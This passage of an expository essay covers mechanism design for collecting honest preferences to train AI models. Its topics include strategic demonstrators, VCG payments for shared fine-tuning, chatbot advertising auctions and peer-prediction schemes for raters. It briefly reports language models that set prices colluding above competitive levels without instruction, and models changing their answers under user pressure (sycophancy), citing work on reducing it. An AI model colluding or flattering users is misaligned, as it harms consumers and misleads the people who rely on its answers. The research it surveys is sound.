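The people who still lie hardly mind which of their two favourite dishes they get. At b = 1, they lie only if the two dishes' values are within 1/9 of each other.

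### Taking turns at the controls

A person who demonstrates many times has more to lose by misrepresenting her preferences. In the earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues study a "bandit apprentice" game in which several people take turns operating a shared robot. The person operating it picks an action from a fixed list, and everyone receives a reward equal to what that action is worth to them. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards. After each person has had T turns, the robot chooses one action itself.

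Suppose a person's favourite action is worth 0.5 to her and the next best 0.4. Each false choice costs her at least 0.1, and the robot's single action cannot gain her more than 0.5. More than five false choices therefore cannot pay, whether she has 20 turns or 2,000. In general, any strategy in which she is honest on less than a share g of her turns is worse than complete honesty if

T > R* / ((1 − g) × Δ),

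where R* is the value of her favourite and Δ is its lead over the next best. For g = 90%, she needs more than 50 turns.

Five false choices could still do harm if the robot reacted strongly to each one. Fickinger and colleagues have the robot treat each person's most frequent choice as her vote and take the action with the most votes. To change her vote, she has to lie on at least half her turns, which cannot benefit her once the number of turns, T, is above 2R*/Δ, or 10 in this example. The rule has no dictator and can choose among more than two actions. Gibbard's theorem would forbid such a rule from also removing the benefit of lying if people lost nothing by making false demonstrations.

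These results depend heavily on the robot acting only once. If it acts 1,000 times and she values each action as much as one of her own, she needs more than 10,000 turns before her own stake keeps her honest. A learner that watches people briefly and then works for years gives them a much weaker reason to be honest, unless they care little about the distant future.

The argument also requires that nobody reacts to her choices, although the model allows people to base their choices on what others have done. If a colleague would respond to her choosing her favourite action by spending his turns on the one she hates, she might do better to hide her preference, however many turns she had.

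### What honest favourites leave out

Honest demonstrations can still leave a robot without the information it needs. When it serves one person, her favourite action is all it has to know. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several people, even perfectly honest choices can leave it making the wrong decision indefinitely. Consider two pairs of people with three possible actions:

| | A | B | C |
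|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: one person's values | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| First pair: the other's values | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First pair: total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second pair: one person's values | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Second pair: the other's values | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second pair: total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both pairs, one person always chooses A and the other always chooses C, so the robot cannot tell the pairs apart. But B is best for the first pair and worst for the second, so whatever the robot does, one of the pairs loses something on average every time it acts. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best action, therefore grows in proportion to time. More observation would help only if people sometimes chose their second-best action, which a large stake discourages.

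Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that gets each person's full ranking of the actions from her behaviour. There are m rounds, one for each possible action. In each round, everyone picks an action, but the robot carries out a person's pick only if she has not picked it before. An action earns 1 point if she picks it in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. After each round there is a small chance that the robot stops and chooses an action at random, and these chances add up to one half. If the robot completes all the rounds, it draws an action with probability proportional to the action's points. Since people prefer rewards sooner and the game may end early, each person has a reason to pick her favourite first, then her second choice, and so on.

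The mechanism's guarantee comes from Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*. They measure a rule's distortion, which is the best possible total reward divided by the expected total under the rule, in the worst case. They assume that each person's values add up to 1, so an action she ranks kth cannot be worth more than 1/k to her. An action's points are therefore at least as high as its total value to the group. If the best action has many points, the draw is fairly likely to select it. If it has few, it cannot be much better than average, and the random choice does nearly as well. The distortion is at most

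2 × √(m × (ln m + 1)),

which is of order √(m log m). With 100 actions, the group is sure of at least 1/47 of the best possible total on average. Choosing at random guarantees only 1/100, but has the better guarantee when there are fewer than 15 actions. For the first pair in the table, the mechanism gives an average total of 0.66, compared with 0.67 for a random choice and 0.8 for the compromise.

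Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* that this rule is strategyproof even when people simply submit rankings, so its resistance to lying does not come from the stake. Collecting the rankings through behaviour introduces a loophole. Repeating an earlier choice gives no points to any action, so a person can withhold points from actions she considers worthless. Suppose she values only A, and one other person ranks C first, then B, then A. Picking A three times, instead of A, B and C in turn, raises A's chance in the final draw from 36% to 47%. The designer could close the loophole by making her choose something new in each round.

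Ebadian and colleagues also show that strategyproofness accounts for little of the loss. No strategyproof rule that uses only rankings can have distortion below order √(m log m), but even without strategyproofness, the best such rule has distortion of order √m. With 1,000 options, the two differ by a factor of about 2.6, ignoring constants. Most of the loss comes from not knowing how strongly people feel. Asking each person to put a value on a small number of options can keep distortion below a constant, however many options there are, but people could then exaggerate those values.

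Favourites are more informative when each person's loss is her distance from the chosen option. In that case, picking one person's favourite at random keeps the expected total distance below three times the minimum, according to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023). For the users who want formality settings of 2, 3 and 7, a random pick gives an average total distance of 6.67, compared with 5 for the best setting.

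### Where people have such a stake

Paid work is an obvious source of demonstrations in which people have a stake. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. The company explained that "our models need real examples of how people actually use [computers]" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). An employee who worked badly to mislead the model would also damage her own results. But if she expected the model to take over her job, she might care more about that than about a few poor days at work.

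After more than 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Pausing protects privacy, but it also lets employees shape the data with almost no loss to themselves. An employee could do her work properly and pause the logging during tasks she did not want a model to learn. Whatever she would lose by demonstrating a task dishonestly does nothing to discourage her from leaving it out. Meta later suspended the programme after protests and an internal leak of the collected data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

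A stake also has to reward a person for acting on the preference the developer wants to learn. Fickinger and colleagues use the same reward function for a person's own actions and for the robot's, but a person may want the robot to act differently than she does. The St. Louis drivers who run short yellow lights, for example, may want self-driving cars to be more careful. A larger stake would give the developer a more accurate record of how these drivers drive, but not of how they want self-driving cars to drive.

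The same difficulty affects their remedy for Tay, Microsoft's chatbot. They argue that users would not have taught it racist remarks if it had learned from their work accounts instead of anonymous Twitter accounts, because they would have risked more by making such remarks there. That is plausible, but the risk would have come from employers and colleagues, and would have applied to sincere remarks as well as false ones. People at work also hide opinions they hold, so a chatbot trained this way would learn what people are willing to say in front of their employer.

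People who compare chatbot answers for pay usually have no such stake. They don't use the answer they choose, and they earn the same whichever one they click, so b is close to zero. Whether they have a reason to lie depends on whether they care about the model. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) distinguishes people with a direct interest in the outcome from those who don't care how anyone uses their report but may misreport because finding the right answer takes effort. Many paid raters probably belong to the second group, and the main risk with them is careless clicking.

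An ordinary chatbot user who chooses between two answers has a slightly larger stake if the conversation continues from the one she picks. But she has already read both, so she can pick the worse one and still use the better one. A programmer who accepts a coding assistant's suggestion has much more at stake, since she has to use the code as it is or spend time fixing it.

When raters have nothing material to lose, developers might use their dislike of lying to keep them honest. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could gain by coordinating on an outcome that the designer did not want. They were substantially more truthful when the wording made the deceptive action an explicit lie. Adding an option that made honesty the weakly better strategy had a smaller and less certain effect. A developer could easily change a rating form to ask "Which answer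 do you personally prefer?" instead of "Which answer should win?" This may not stop someone with strong political reasons to lie, though, and in the cheap-talk experiments a moral dislike of lying seemed to explain little of people's honesty.

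## Can payments make people report their preferences truthfully?

The theorems that rule out every truthful method except dictatorships and lotteries apply only when nobody pays. If developers can charge people for their influence on a model, they can choose the answer with the highest total reward, which reflects how strongly each person feels, and still make honesty everyone's best choice. This requires people to be able to value the model's behaviour in money.

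### Paying for the loss one causes

William Vickrey designed an auction in 1961 in which bidders do best by reporting their true values, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to shared decisions in the early 1970s. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value. It then charges each participant the loss she causes the others, which is what they would have got without her minus what they get with her.

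Suppose three customers share a model that can write in style X or style Y. X is worth 6 to A and nothing to the others. Y is worth 4 to B, 3 to C and nothing to A. If everyone reports honestly, Y wins by 7 to 6. Without B, X would have won and A and C would have gained a total of 6 instead of 3, so B pays the difference of 3. C pays 2 by the same calculation. A pays nothing, because Y would have won without her.

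A could get X by claiming that it is worth 8 to her, but she would then pay 7 for a style worth 6 to her, because B and C lose 7. B gains nothing by claiming less than his true value, because his charge stays at 3 for any claim above 3. If he claims less than 3, X wins and he loses his net gain of 1.

The general argument is short. Once the others have reported, a participant's payoff is

her true value + the others' reported values − the others' total without her.

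Her report cannot affect the last term, so she wants the outcome with the highest sum of the first two. The rule chooses this outcome if she reports honestly. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, add that under weak assumptions no other strategyproof auction always finds the best outcome without charging or paying the losers.

VCG charges make even averaging strategyproof. Suppose the users who want formality settings of 2, 3 and 7 each lose money equal to the squared distance between the chosen setting and their ideal. The setting with the highest total value is then the average, 4. Without the third user, the average would be 2.5, and the other two would lose a total of 0.5. They lose 5 when the setting is 4, so the third user pays the difference of 4.5. If she reports 10 instead of 7, her own loss falls from 9 to 4, but her charge rises from 4.5 to 12.5.

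The rule also does well in the example where ten raters each have a favourite answer worth 1 to them, and a compromise answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. VCG picks the compromise, and nobody pays, because the compromise would still have won if any one rater had been left out.

### Charging groups that share a fine-tuned model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply the rule to a firm that fine-tunes one language model for several paying groups, such as the hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The firm trains the model to maximise

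the sum over groups of (size × average reward) − a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Without payments, this objective rewards exaggeration. Suppose a group likes some answers better than others but sees some value in all of them. Sun and colleagues prove that it can always gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report, as long as training leaves every answer some chance of appearing. If that answer is already worth nothing to the group, another lie usually works. A group can also overstate its size.

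To extend VCG to this objective, Sun and colleagues calculate each group's charge from the other groups' rewards and the drift penalty, as if the starting model were one more participant. Suppose two groups have one member each, and the starting model gives each of two answers half the time. Group 1 values the answers at 1 and 0.5, and group 2 values them at 0.5 and 1. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

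| Group 1 reports | Chance of its favourite answer | Value to group 1 | Charge | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 (honest) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 0 | 62% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

With this penalty, any other payment rule that keeps groups honest can differ from this one only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. The method requires the objective to be a sum, so it does not cover MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whoever does worst.

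A firm will rarely know the reported rewards exactly. If its figures are off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. With errors of up to 0.05, the limit is 0.1 per member, which is more than the 0.06 that group 1 in the example above would gain by lying if there were no charge at all. The guarantee is therefore informative only when the errors are small compared with what a group could gain by lying without a charge.

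Calculating the charges also takes a lot of computation, because for each group the firm has to train an additional model that leaves that group out. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The firm can reuse models saved during the main training run, which requires no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves honesty in theory but can produce negative charges.

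They tested the rule with two simulated groups and a small model, Llama 2 7B. In one task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or by reporting dislike of what the other group liked. With charges, honest reporting was best in every case. The result without charges is more informative, because it shows that crude lies work with real reward models. Honesty was bound to be best with charges, because the researchers chose the best model from a fixed set of blends, where VCG's guarantee holds exactly.

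### Estimating values from comparisons

Few people could write down a reward function in units of money, but most can say which of two options they prefer. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) calculates VCG payments from such comparisons. Its application is electricity demand, not language model training. A grid operator needs households to shift some of their heating or cooling and wants to cause as little total discomfort as possible. Because the households are suppliers here, the operator pays each of them what its participation saves the others.

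The operator asks each household to compare K pairs of options, chosen to be as informative as possible. It estimates the household's costs from the answers with the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, then uses the estimates to choose an allocation and the payments. A household can still gain by lying because the estimates contain errors, but with high probability it gains at most on the order of d/√K, where d is the number of features that determine its costs. Asking 100 times as many questions cuts this limit to a tenth.

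The Pessimistic Median of Kleine Buening and colleagues limits the gain from lying at a similar rate, but it doesn't take into account how strongly people feel about their preferences. Payments let the operator use this information, so the whole shortfall from the best allocation disappears as more answers come in.

In a repeated version, the operator alternates between asking questions and acting on what it has learned. It pays households a fixed sum for answering, so their answers don't affect their income during the questioning periods. The acting periods gradually lengthen, and acting takes up about 89% of the rounds in the hundredth cycle. Over T rounds, the total gain from lying and the total loss of efficiency each grow at most in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the number of rounds increases a thousandfold, the upper limit on the average loss per round therefore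 falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

In simulations, Landolt and colleagues had one household answer as if its costs were higher or lower than they really were. Its true cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows its largest gain in any run after 1,000 questions, compared with a rule that pays each household the cost it appears to have.

| Error in the cost parameters | Largest gain when paid its apparent cost | Largest gain under VCG |
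|---|---|---|
| 0.2 too low | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 too low | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 too high | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 too high | 0.22 | 0.01 |

These households answered far more questions than most real ones would, and their choices followed the formula exactly. The operator also knew how noisy their choices were. This matters because someone who picks A over B 73% of the time may value A at $1 more and choose carefully, or at $10 more and choose carelessly. The correct payments in these two cases differ by a factor of ten, but comparisons alone cannot distinguish them. A developer could tell them apart by attaching money to the options, for example by asking whether the person prefers A or B plus $5.

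### When the developer cannot find the best outcome

VCG requires the developer to find the outcome with the highest reported total. This is easy with two styles, but nobody can search every reply that a chatbot could write. Suppose that in the example with three customers, the developer instead picks the style with the highest single report. If everyone is honest, he picks X, because A's 6 is higher than B's 4. If B claims 6.5, the developer picks Y, and the VCG formula charges B 3 for a style worth 4 to him, so B gains 1 by lying.

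B's lie also raises the true total from 6 to 7. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) explains that with VCG payments, the only reason to lie is to help the algorithm find a better outcome. But when several people try to correct the algorithm at once, each guessing what the others will report, the outcome becomes unpredictable and can be inefficient. Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions of several items, essentially every reasonable shortcut can give people a reason to lie.

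They propose letting people appeal. Each participant states her values and can also suggest other reports for the algorithm to try. The mechanism keeps the result with the highest total according to the stated values. B could then honestly report 4 and ask the developer to try 6.5 as well.

Another solution is to search a limited set of outcomes exactly, as Sun and colleagues did in their experiment. Honest reporting is then the best strategy as long as nobody's report affects which outcomes are in the set. A real firm might violate this condition if it built its set of models from the groups' own reports.

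### How MOSAIC sells influence over a reply

Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, designed an auction called MOSAIC for advertisers who want a chatbot to mention them. Ideally, the platform would fine-tune a new model for each question, maximising the advertisers' total reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the ordinary chatbot. A higher τ keeps replies closer to what the chatbot would have written anyway. Since training a model for every question is far too expensive, MOSAIC works with finished replies:

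1. A language model writes M candidate replies to the user's question.
2. Each advertiser reports how much each candidate is worth to it.
3. The platform gives each candidate a weight and draws one at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
4. It charges each advertiser according to its influence on the draw.

The weight of a candidate is

exp(total reported value / τ) × (its probability under the ordinary chatbot / its probability under the model that wrote it).

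The second factor corrects for using a different model to generate the candidates. As M grows, the distribution of the draw approaches the output distribution of the ideal fine-tuned model.

Honesty remains an advertiser's best strategy even when the result is far from that ideal. The weighted draw exactly solves the smaller problem of finding the best lottery over these M candidates, with a penalty for departing from the chatbot's own preferences among them. Soumalias and colleagues derive their charges from a 1987 theorem by Jean-Charles Rochet that identifies which rules can be made truthful with payments. They then adjust the charges so that an advertiser who does not care about the reply pays nothing. With this adjustment, the average charge equals the VCG charge for the smaller problem, with the drift penalty included as in Sun and colleagues' rule.

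Suppose τ is 1 and the platform is choosing between two equally natural candidate replies, one of which mentions a music school. The mention is worth 2 to the school, and the other reply is worth 1 to a rival. If the school reports its value honestly, the platform chooses the mention 73% of the time, and the school pays 0.46 on average, for an average net gain of 1.00. If the school claims that the mention is worth 4, the platform chooses it 95% of the time, but the average charge rises to 1.07 and the school's average net gain falls to 0.83.

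Soumalias and colleagues tested the auction on 50 questions with 25 random seeds each, using Llama 2 as the chatbot and two invented advertisers per question. When the ordinary chatbot wrote the candidate replies, it rarely mentioned a brand, and the auction did not increase the advertisers' reward. When the model writing the candidates had short descriptions of the advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated ideal. Even four of these candidates did better than 20 from the ordinary chatbot. The auction needed about as much computation as five ordinary replies.

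*LLM-Auction*, a later proposal for chatbot advertising, argues that methods of this kind are hard to use on busy services because the extra computation they need grows with the number of advertisers or candidates. Soumalias and colleagues had already argued that the platform can write and score the candidates in parallel, so users need not wait longer.

The descriptions create a possible loophole, because an advertiser can influence the candidates by rewording its own description. Soumalias and colleagues say that descriptions should be accurate and easy to check. Staying out of the auction also carries a risk, since the reply may favour a rival. The auction guarantees an advertiser a non-negative average gain only if none of the candidates would harm it.

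The person who asked the question reports nothing. Her interests count only as far as the ordinary chatbot serves them and τ keeps the reply close to the one that chatbot would give. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) describes an auction that includes ordinary content in the total it maximises and admits an advertisement only if the advertisement raises that total.

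### Auctions for one token at a time

An earlier design sells influence over each token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at each step. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes a token auction in which each advertiser supplies its own language model and bids a single number. The auction combines the models' probabilities for the next token, for example by taking an average weighted by the bids, and then draws a token.

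A higher bid must never move the combined probabilities away from those of the bidder's own model. Averaging the models' probabilities meets this condition, but averaging the logarithms of the probabilities does not. When a combining rule meets the condition, Dütting and colleagues can set a second-price charge. An advertiser pays only if its bid changed the token drawn, and it pays the lowest bid that would have changed it.

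The auction assumes that the advertisers' models are public knowledge. Dütting and colleagues think it implausible that an advertiser could benefit from misreporting something as opaque as a language model's probabilities. Soumalias and colleagues disagree, and a simple example supports them. Suppose two advertisers bid the same amount, and their models give a token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The average is 0.5. If the first advertiser instead submits a model that always chooses the token, the average rises to 0.6, which is closer to what it wants. It pays somewhat more, but the extra payment is not guaranteed to exceed the gain.

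Soumalias and colleagues also point out that an advertiser can pay for a sentence about cheap flights to Hawaii and then lose the auction for the token that would have named its brand. MOSAIC avoids this problem because advertisers value whole replies.

### Do people tell the truth when it pays?

Laboratory experiments on VCG are discouraging. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *The Pivotal Mechanism Versus the Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, review several experiments in which people decided together whether to fund a project. In a 2000 study by Attiyeh and colleagues, fewer than 10% of bids were truthful. In a 2001 study by Kawagoe and Mori, 16% of bids were truthful, rising to 47% when participants also received tables showing what each choice would earn them.

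Confusion is probably part of the reason, since the tables helped so much. The rule also gives people little feedback. In the example with the three customers, B gets the same result whether he claims 4 or 40, so he would not learn from experience that exaggerating can cost him money. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many strategyproof rules also have equilibria with bad outcomes. If A claims 20 and the other two expect to lose and claim nothing, X wins. Neither B nor C can do better alone, because changing the result would cost him 20.

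Untruthful bids can still lead to good decisions. Homma and colleagues report that VCG was the most efficient of five ways of funding a public good that Healy compared in 2006. In their own experiment, pairs of participants made the right decision more often under VCG than when they offered contributions, but they kept less of the potential gain. Advertisers' bidding software would presumably handle the rule better than laboratory participants do.

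### Collusion and leftover money

VCG protects against one person lying alone, but two people can easily defeat it together. Suppose X is worth 8 to A instead of 6, so that X should win by 8 to 7. B and C agree to claim 9 each for Y. Y wins by 18 to 8, and A gets nothing. B and C pay nothing, because Y would still have won if either of them had been absent.

Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same trick in radio spectrum auctions, and note that a single bidder can also carry it out under two names. Opening a second account is easy on most websites. A developer could check identities, but this would not stop two real customers from making a deal. Software may produce the same result without an agreement. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), language models that set prices for competing firms have arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to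 collude.

The money collected is also hard to return. In the original example, B and C pay 5 in total, and the developer cannot simply refund it, because a refund that depended on their reports would give them a new reason to lie. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022) calls VCG "extravagant" because it can produce large surpluses. The surplus is revenue for an advertising platform but a loss for groups that want to share a model at cost, which helps to explain why Homma and colleagues' participants kept less of their gains.

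Some payment schemes work without a central collector. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026), participants who train a model together pay each other directly, in pairs. This suits organisations that already exchange updates during training, but not thousands of raters who have no contact with one another.

VCG may also raise too little money. In the example with ten raters, nobody pays anything, so the developer would have to cover the cost of training some other way. Ausubel and Milgrom consider low revenue a decisive objection for most sellers and describe practical uses of the design as rare at best. But Facebook was selling advertisements through a VCG auction by 2014.

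### Whose money counts?

The proof that honest reporting is best assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a person no matter how much she has already paid. This assumption fails for anyone on a tight budget. Someone with $7 might pay $6 more for style X than for style Y when Y is free, but if Y already costs $5, she can pay only $2 more for X.

Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, show that allowing even one preference of this kind can make dictatorship unavoidable again. They consider strategyproof rules for three or more options that involve no randomness, can select any option and never pay participants. They also require that an honest participant never end up worse off than if she got her least favourite option for free. If the designer has to allow for all the usual preferences and one of this kind, the only rules that meet these conditions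 let one person choose the option she likes best, given a fixed price for each. The result matters less when the designer knows people's budgets, or when the charges are so small that budgets hardly matter.

The unit used to measure reward can also give people a reason to misreport. Sun and colleagues rescale reward models so that, for example, everyone's favourite answer is worth 1. In the example with two groups, suppose each point of reward is worth $10 to group 1, but the firm charges $1 per point. Group 1 then gains a net $7.47 by reporting honestly and $7.99 by exaggerating.

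Even if everyone is honest, VCG chooses the outcome with the highest total willingness to pay, which can differ greatly from how much people benefit. In the earlier example of a chatbot that advises 100 college applicants about the Pell Grant, suppose 60 richer applicants would each pay 10 cents to leave the grant out. The 40 who need it have so little money that they would each pay only 9 cents to have it mentioned, though it matters far more to them. VCG leaves the grant out because the richer applicants would pay $6.00 in total and the others only $3.60.

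Companies that buy advertising or share a fine-tuned model already accept paying for influence. Soumalias and colleagues limit their proposal to settings where "it is reasonable to charge monetary payments". Few people would consider such charges reasonable for a public model that gives medical or voting advice. Each charge could be tiny. If 3,000 users shared the formality setting, someone who wanted 7 when the others averaged 4 would pay only about 0.003. But the developer would have to verify 3,000 identities and collect the money, and richer users would still have more influence.

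A developer could instead give everyone the same number of points to bid with. Ma and colleagues list points among the currencies that can violate VCG's assumption about money. If points have no other use, a charge of 7 points will not stop A from claiming that a style worth 6 to her is worth 8. If she can save points for later decisions, the charge deters her only as much as she expects to care about those decisions.

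## How can raters be paid for honesty when no right answer is known?

VCG payments are meant for people who care how the model turns out. Many paid raters probably care more about their fee and the time it takes to earn it. If a developer pays a flat rate per comparison, such a rater earns the most per hour by clicking without reading. The developer could pay for accuracy if the questions had right answers, but can't look up which of two replies a rater prefers. Most proposals therefore compare a rater's answer with other people's answers or with the rater's own earlier ones.

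### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest scheme pays two raters when they give the same answer. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two players described the same image and scored if their descriptions matched. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

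Preferences create the same problem. Suppose a developer asks raters to compare replies in a new style with replies in the old one. Before reading any, the raters all believe there is a 5/8 chance that 90% of people prefer the new style and a 3/8 chance that only half do, so each expects 75% of people to prefer it, on average. Each rater treats her own taste as evidence about everyone else's, so her estimate rises to 80% if she prefers the new style and falls to 60% if she prefers the old one.

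If raters earn $1 for agreeing with another rater, one who prefers the old style can expect 40 cents if she says so and 60 cents if she claims to prefer the new one. The payment rewards her for guessing what most people will say.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, pay a rater for the prediction that her answer implies. If she reports that she prefers the new style, the developer treats this as a forecast that the other rater will choose it with probability 80%. If she reports the old style, he treats it as a forecast of 60%. He then pays her by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster earns most on average by giving her true probability. One such rule is

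payment = 1 − (1 − probability she gave to what the other rater said)².

| She reports | Payment if the other says "new" | Payment if the other says "old" | Average if she prefers the new style | Average if she prefers the old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.84 | $0.72 |
| Old | $0.84 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.76 |

Whichever style she prefers, she earns 4 cents more by saying so if the other rater is honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but the scheme isn't strategyproof. Lehmann notes that no scheme of this kind can be strategyproof, because each person's payment depends on what the others report.

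The reward for reading the replies is even smaller. A rater who always reports "new" without looking expects 81 cents, while one who reads and answers honestly averages 82. Miller and colleagues point out that a developer can scale up the payments to cover the effort. If reading takes 20 cents' worth of the rater's time, the developer has to multiply the payments by 20. Even after subtracting a constant to make the lowest payment zero, he pays an honest rater an average of $9.20 per comparison.

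Other formulas are cheaper. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) proposes paying more for agreement on a rare answer than on a common one. Suppose the developer pays, for each match, $1 divided by the answer's share of earlier reports. If 75% of earlier reports were "new" and 25% were "old", a match on "new" pays $1.33 and a match on "old" pays $4. A rater who doesn't read expects $1 whatever she reports, while one who reads and reports honestly averages $1.20. The extra 20 cents just covers her reading time, and this formula costs about an eighth as much.

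### The Bayesian Truth Serum

To use peer prediction, the developer has to know what raters believed before they read anything. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids this by asking each person two questions: what her answer is, and what share of people will give each answer. Her own answer then scores

log(actual share of people who gave it / share that people predicted for it).

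The predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards the rater for predicting the shares accurately. It is zero if her prediction is exact and negative otherwise.

In the example, honest raters predict that 80% of raters will choose the new style if they prefer it themselves, and 60% if they don't. If a large group splits evenly between the two styles, the geometric mean of the predictions for the old style is 28%. The old style is then much more common than predicted, and everyone who chose it scores log(0.50/0.28) = 0.57.

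| Answer | Score if 90% prefer the new style | Score if 50% do | Average expected by someone who prefers the new style | Average expected by someone who prefers the old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.15 | −0.33 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Old | −0.76 | 0.57 | −0.43 | 0.24 |

A rater who prefers the old style still thinks that most people disagree with her, but she expects her view to be more common than the others will predict, because many of them prefer the new style and expect others to share their taste. She therefore expects a higher score if she is honest. Prelec proves that this holds generally.

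The original method needs a large group, since it compares predictions with actual shares. Lehmann describes later versions that work with as few as two or three people.

### What raters must believe about each other

These results rely on a common prior, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how tastes are distributed. Peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum also assume that people with the same taste revise those beliefs in the same way. Faltings and colleagues say they know of no situation in which this second assumption is reasonable. Their own method still needs a common prior, but it requires only a weaker condition on how people revise their beliefs. Even the common prior is doubtful, because published datasets show that people often start with very different beliefs, according to Lehmann.

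Under the peer prediction payments above, a rater expects to earn more by reporting "new" whenever she thinks more than 70% of others will report it. Someone who prefers the old style but thinks her taste is unusual might still expect 75% of others to report "new". She then expects to earn 79 cents for honesty and 81 cents for lying.

A common prior is more plausible when all the answers come from the same language model. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, sampled a group of answers to each question from one model and used the Bayesian Truth Serum score as the training reward. Before training, the model changed its answers to true-or-false questions 23% of the time under pressure from a user. After training, it did so 4% of the time, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. This is good evidence that the score can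 be useful without an answer key, but it does not show how people respond to the score.

People can also coordinate on answers that carry no information. If both raters always report "new", peer prediction pays each of them 96 cents, more than the 82 cents they average by being honest. In a 2014 experiment that Lehmann reviews, Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer prediction game repeatedly. The workers soon settled on false reports that paid more, while a control group on a fixed fee was more truthful. The experiment favoured the fixed fee, because collusion was easy and telling the truth took no effort. The Bayesian Truth Serum is also vulnerable. When its two scores count equally, everyone's totals add up to zero, so raters who all click "new" and predict that everyone will do so earn as much on average as honest raters.

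In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a fix that uses several questions. In effect, a rater earns money when their answer matches another rater's answer to the same question, and loses money when it matches the other rater's answer to a different question. Raters who always report "new" match in both cases, so their gains and losses cancel. In the example, honest raters match 70% of the time on the same question and 62.5% of the time across different questions, so at $1 per match they average 7.5 cents. Later work extended the idea to questions with more than two answers.

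Language model developers still have a problem, because two replies often differ in some obvious way, such as length. Raters who always choose the longer reply agree on every shared question. If the longer reply is in the new style half the time, they agree across different questions only half the time, so they average 50 cents without reading the replies.

In most experiments on the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers don't explain the score to participants but simply tell them that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It works quite well. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people gave 44% of their earnings to charity when the donation was real but said they would give 77% when it was hypothetical. Among those told that honesty paid best, the hypothetical figure was 47%. This is evidence that the claim changes behaviour, not that the formula does. The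 claim is also true only if other people are honest and the method's assumptions hold.

There is some evidence that the payments themselves have an effect. In another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants saw their scores without any such claim and became less likely to say they recognised made-up names. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained a related betting scheme to participants. These participants worked harder to gather information than people on a fixed fee, but less hard than people paid for correct answers. Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend using them.

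### Test questions with known answers

A developer can avoid some of this complexity by mixing in a few "golden questions", whose answers he already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a contract that pays raters a base fee plus a bonus if they do well enough on these questions. They argue that golden questions should have nearly certain answers and should look like all the others. They find candidates by selecting the comparisons a reward model is most confident about. In most of the six datasets they tested, the model's choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by confidence.

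They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. A rater who clicks at random has a one-in-four chance of passing two such questions, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten. The harder problem is a rater who does just enough to get the bonus. If her effort were fixed, the risk of misjudging her would fall exponentially as the developer added questions. But a more reliable test lets her reduce her effort until she is only just above the pass mark. By their formula, increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 reduces the variance of the test result by only a little more than half.

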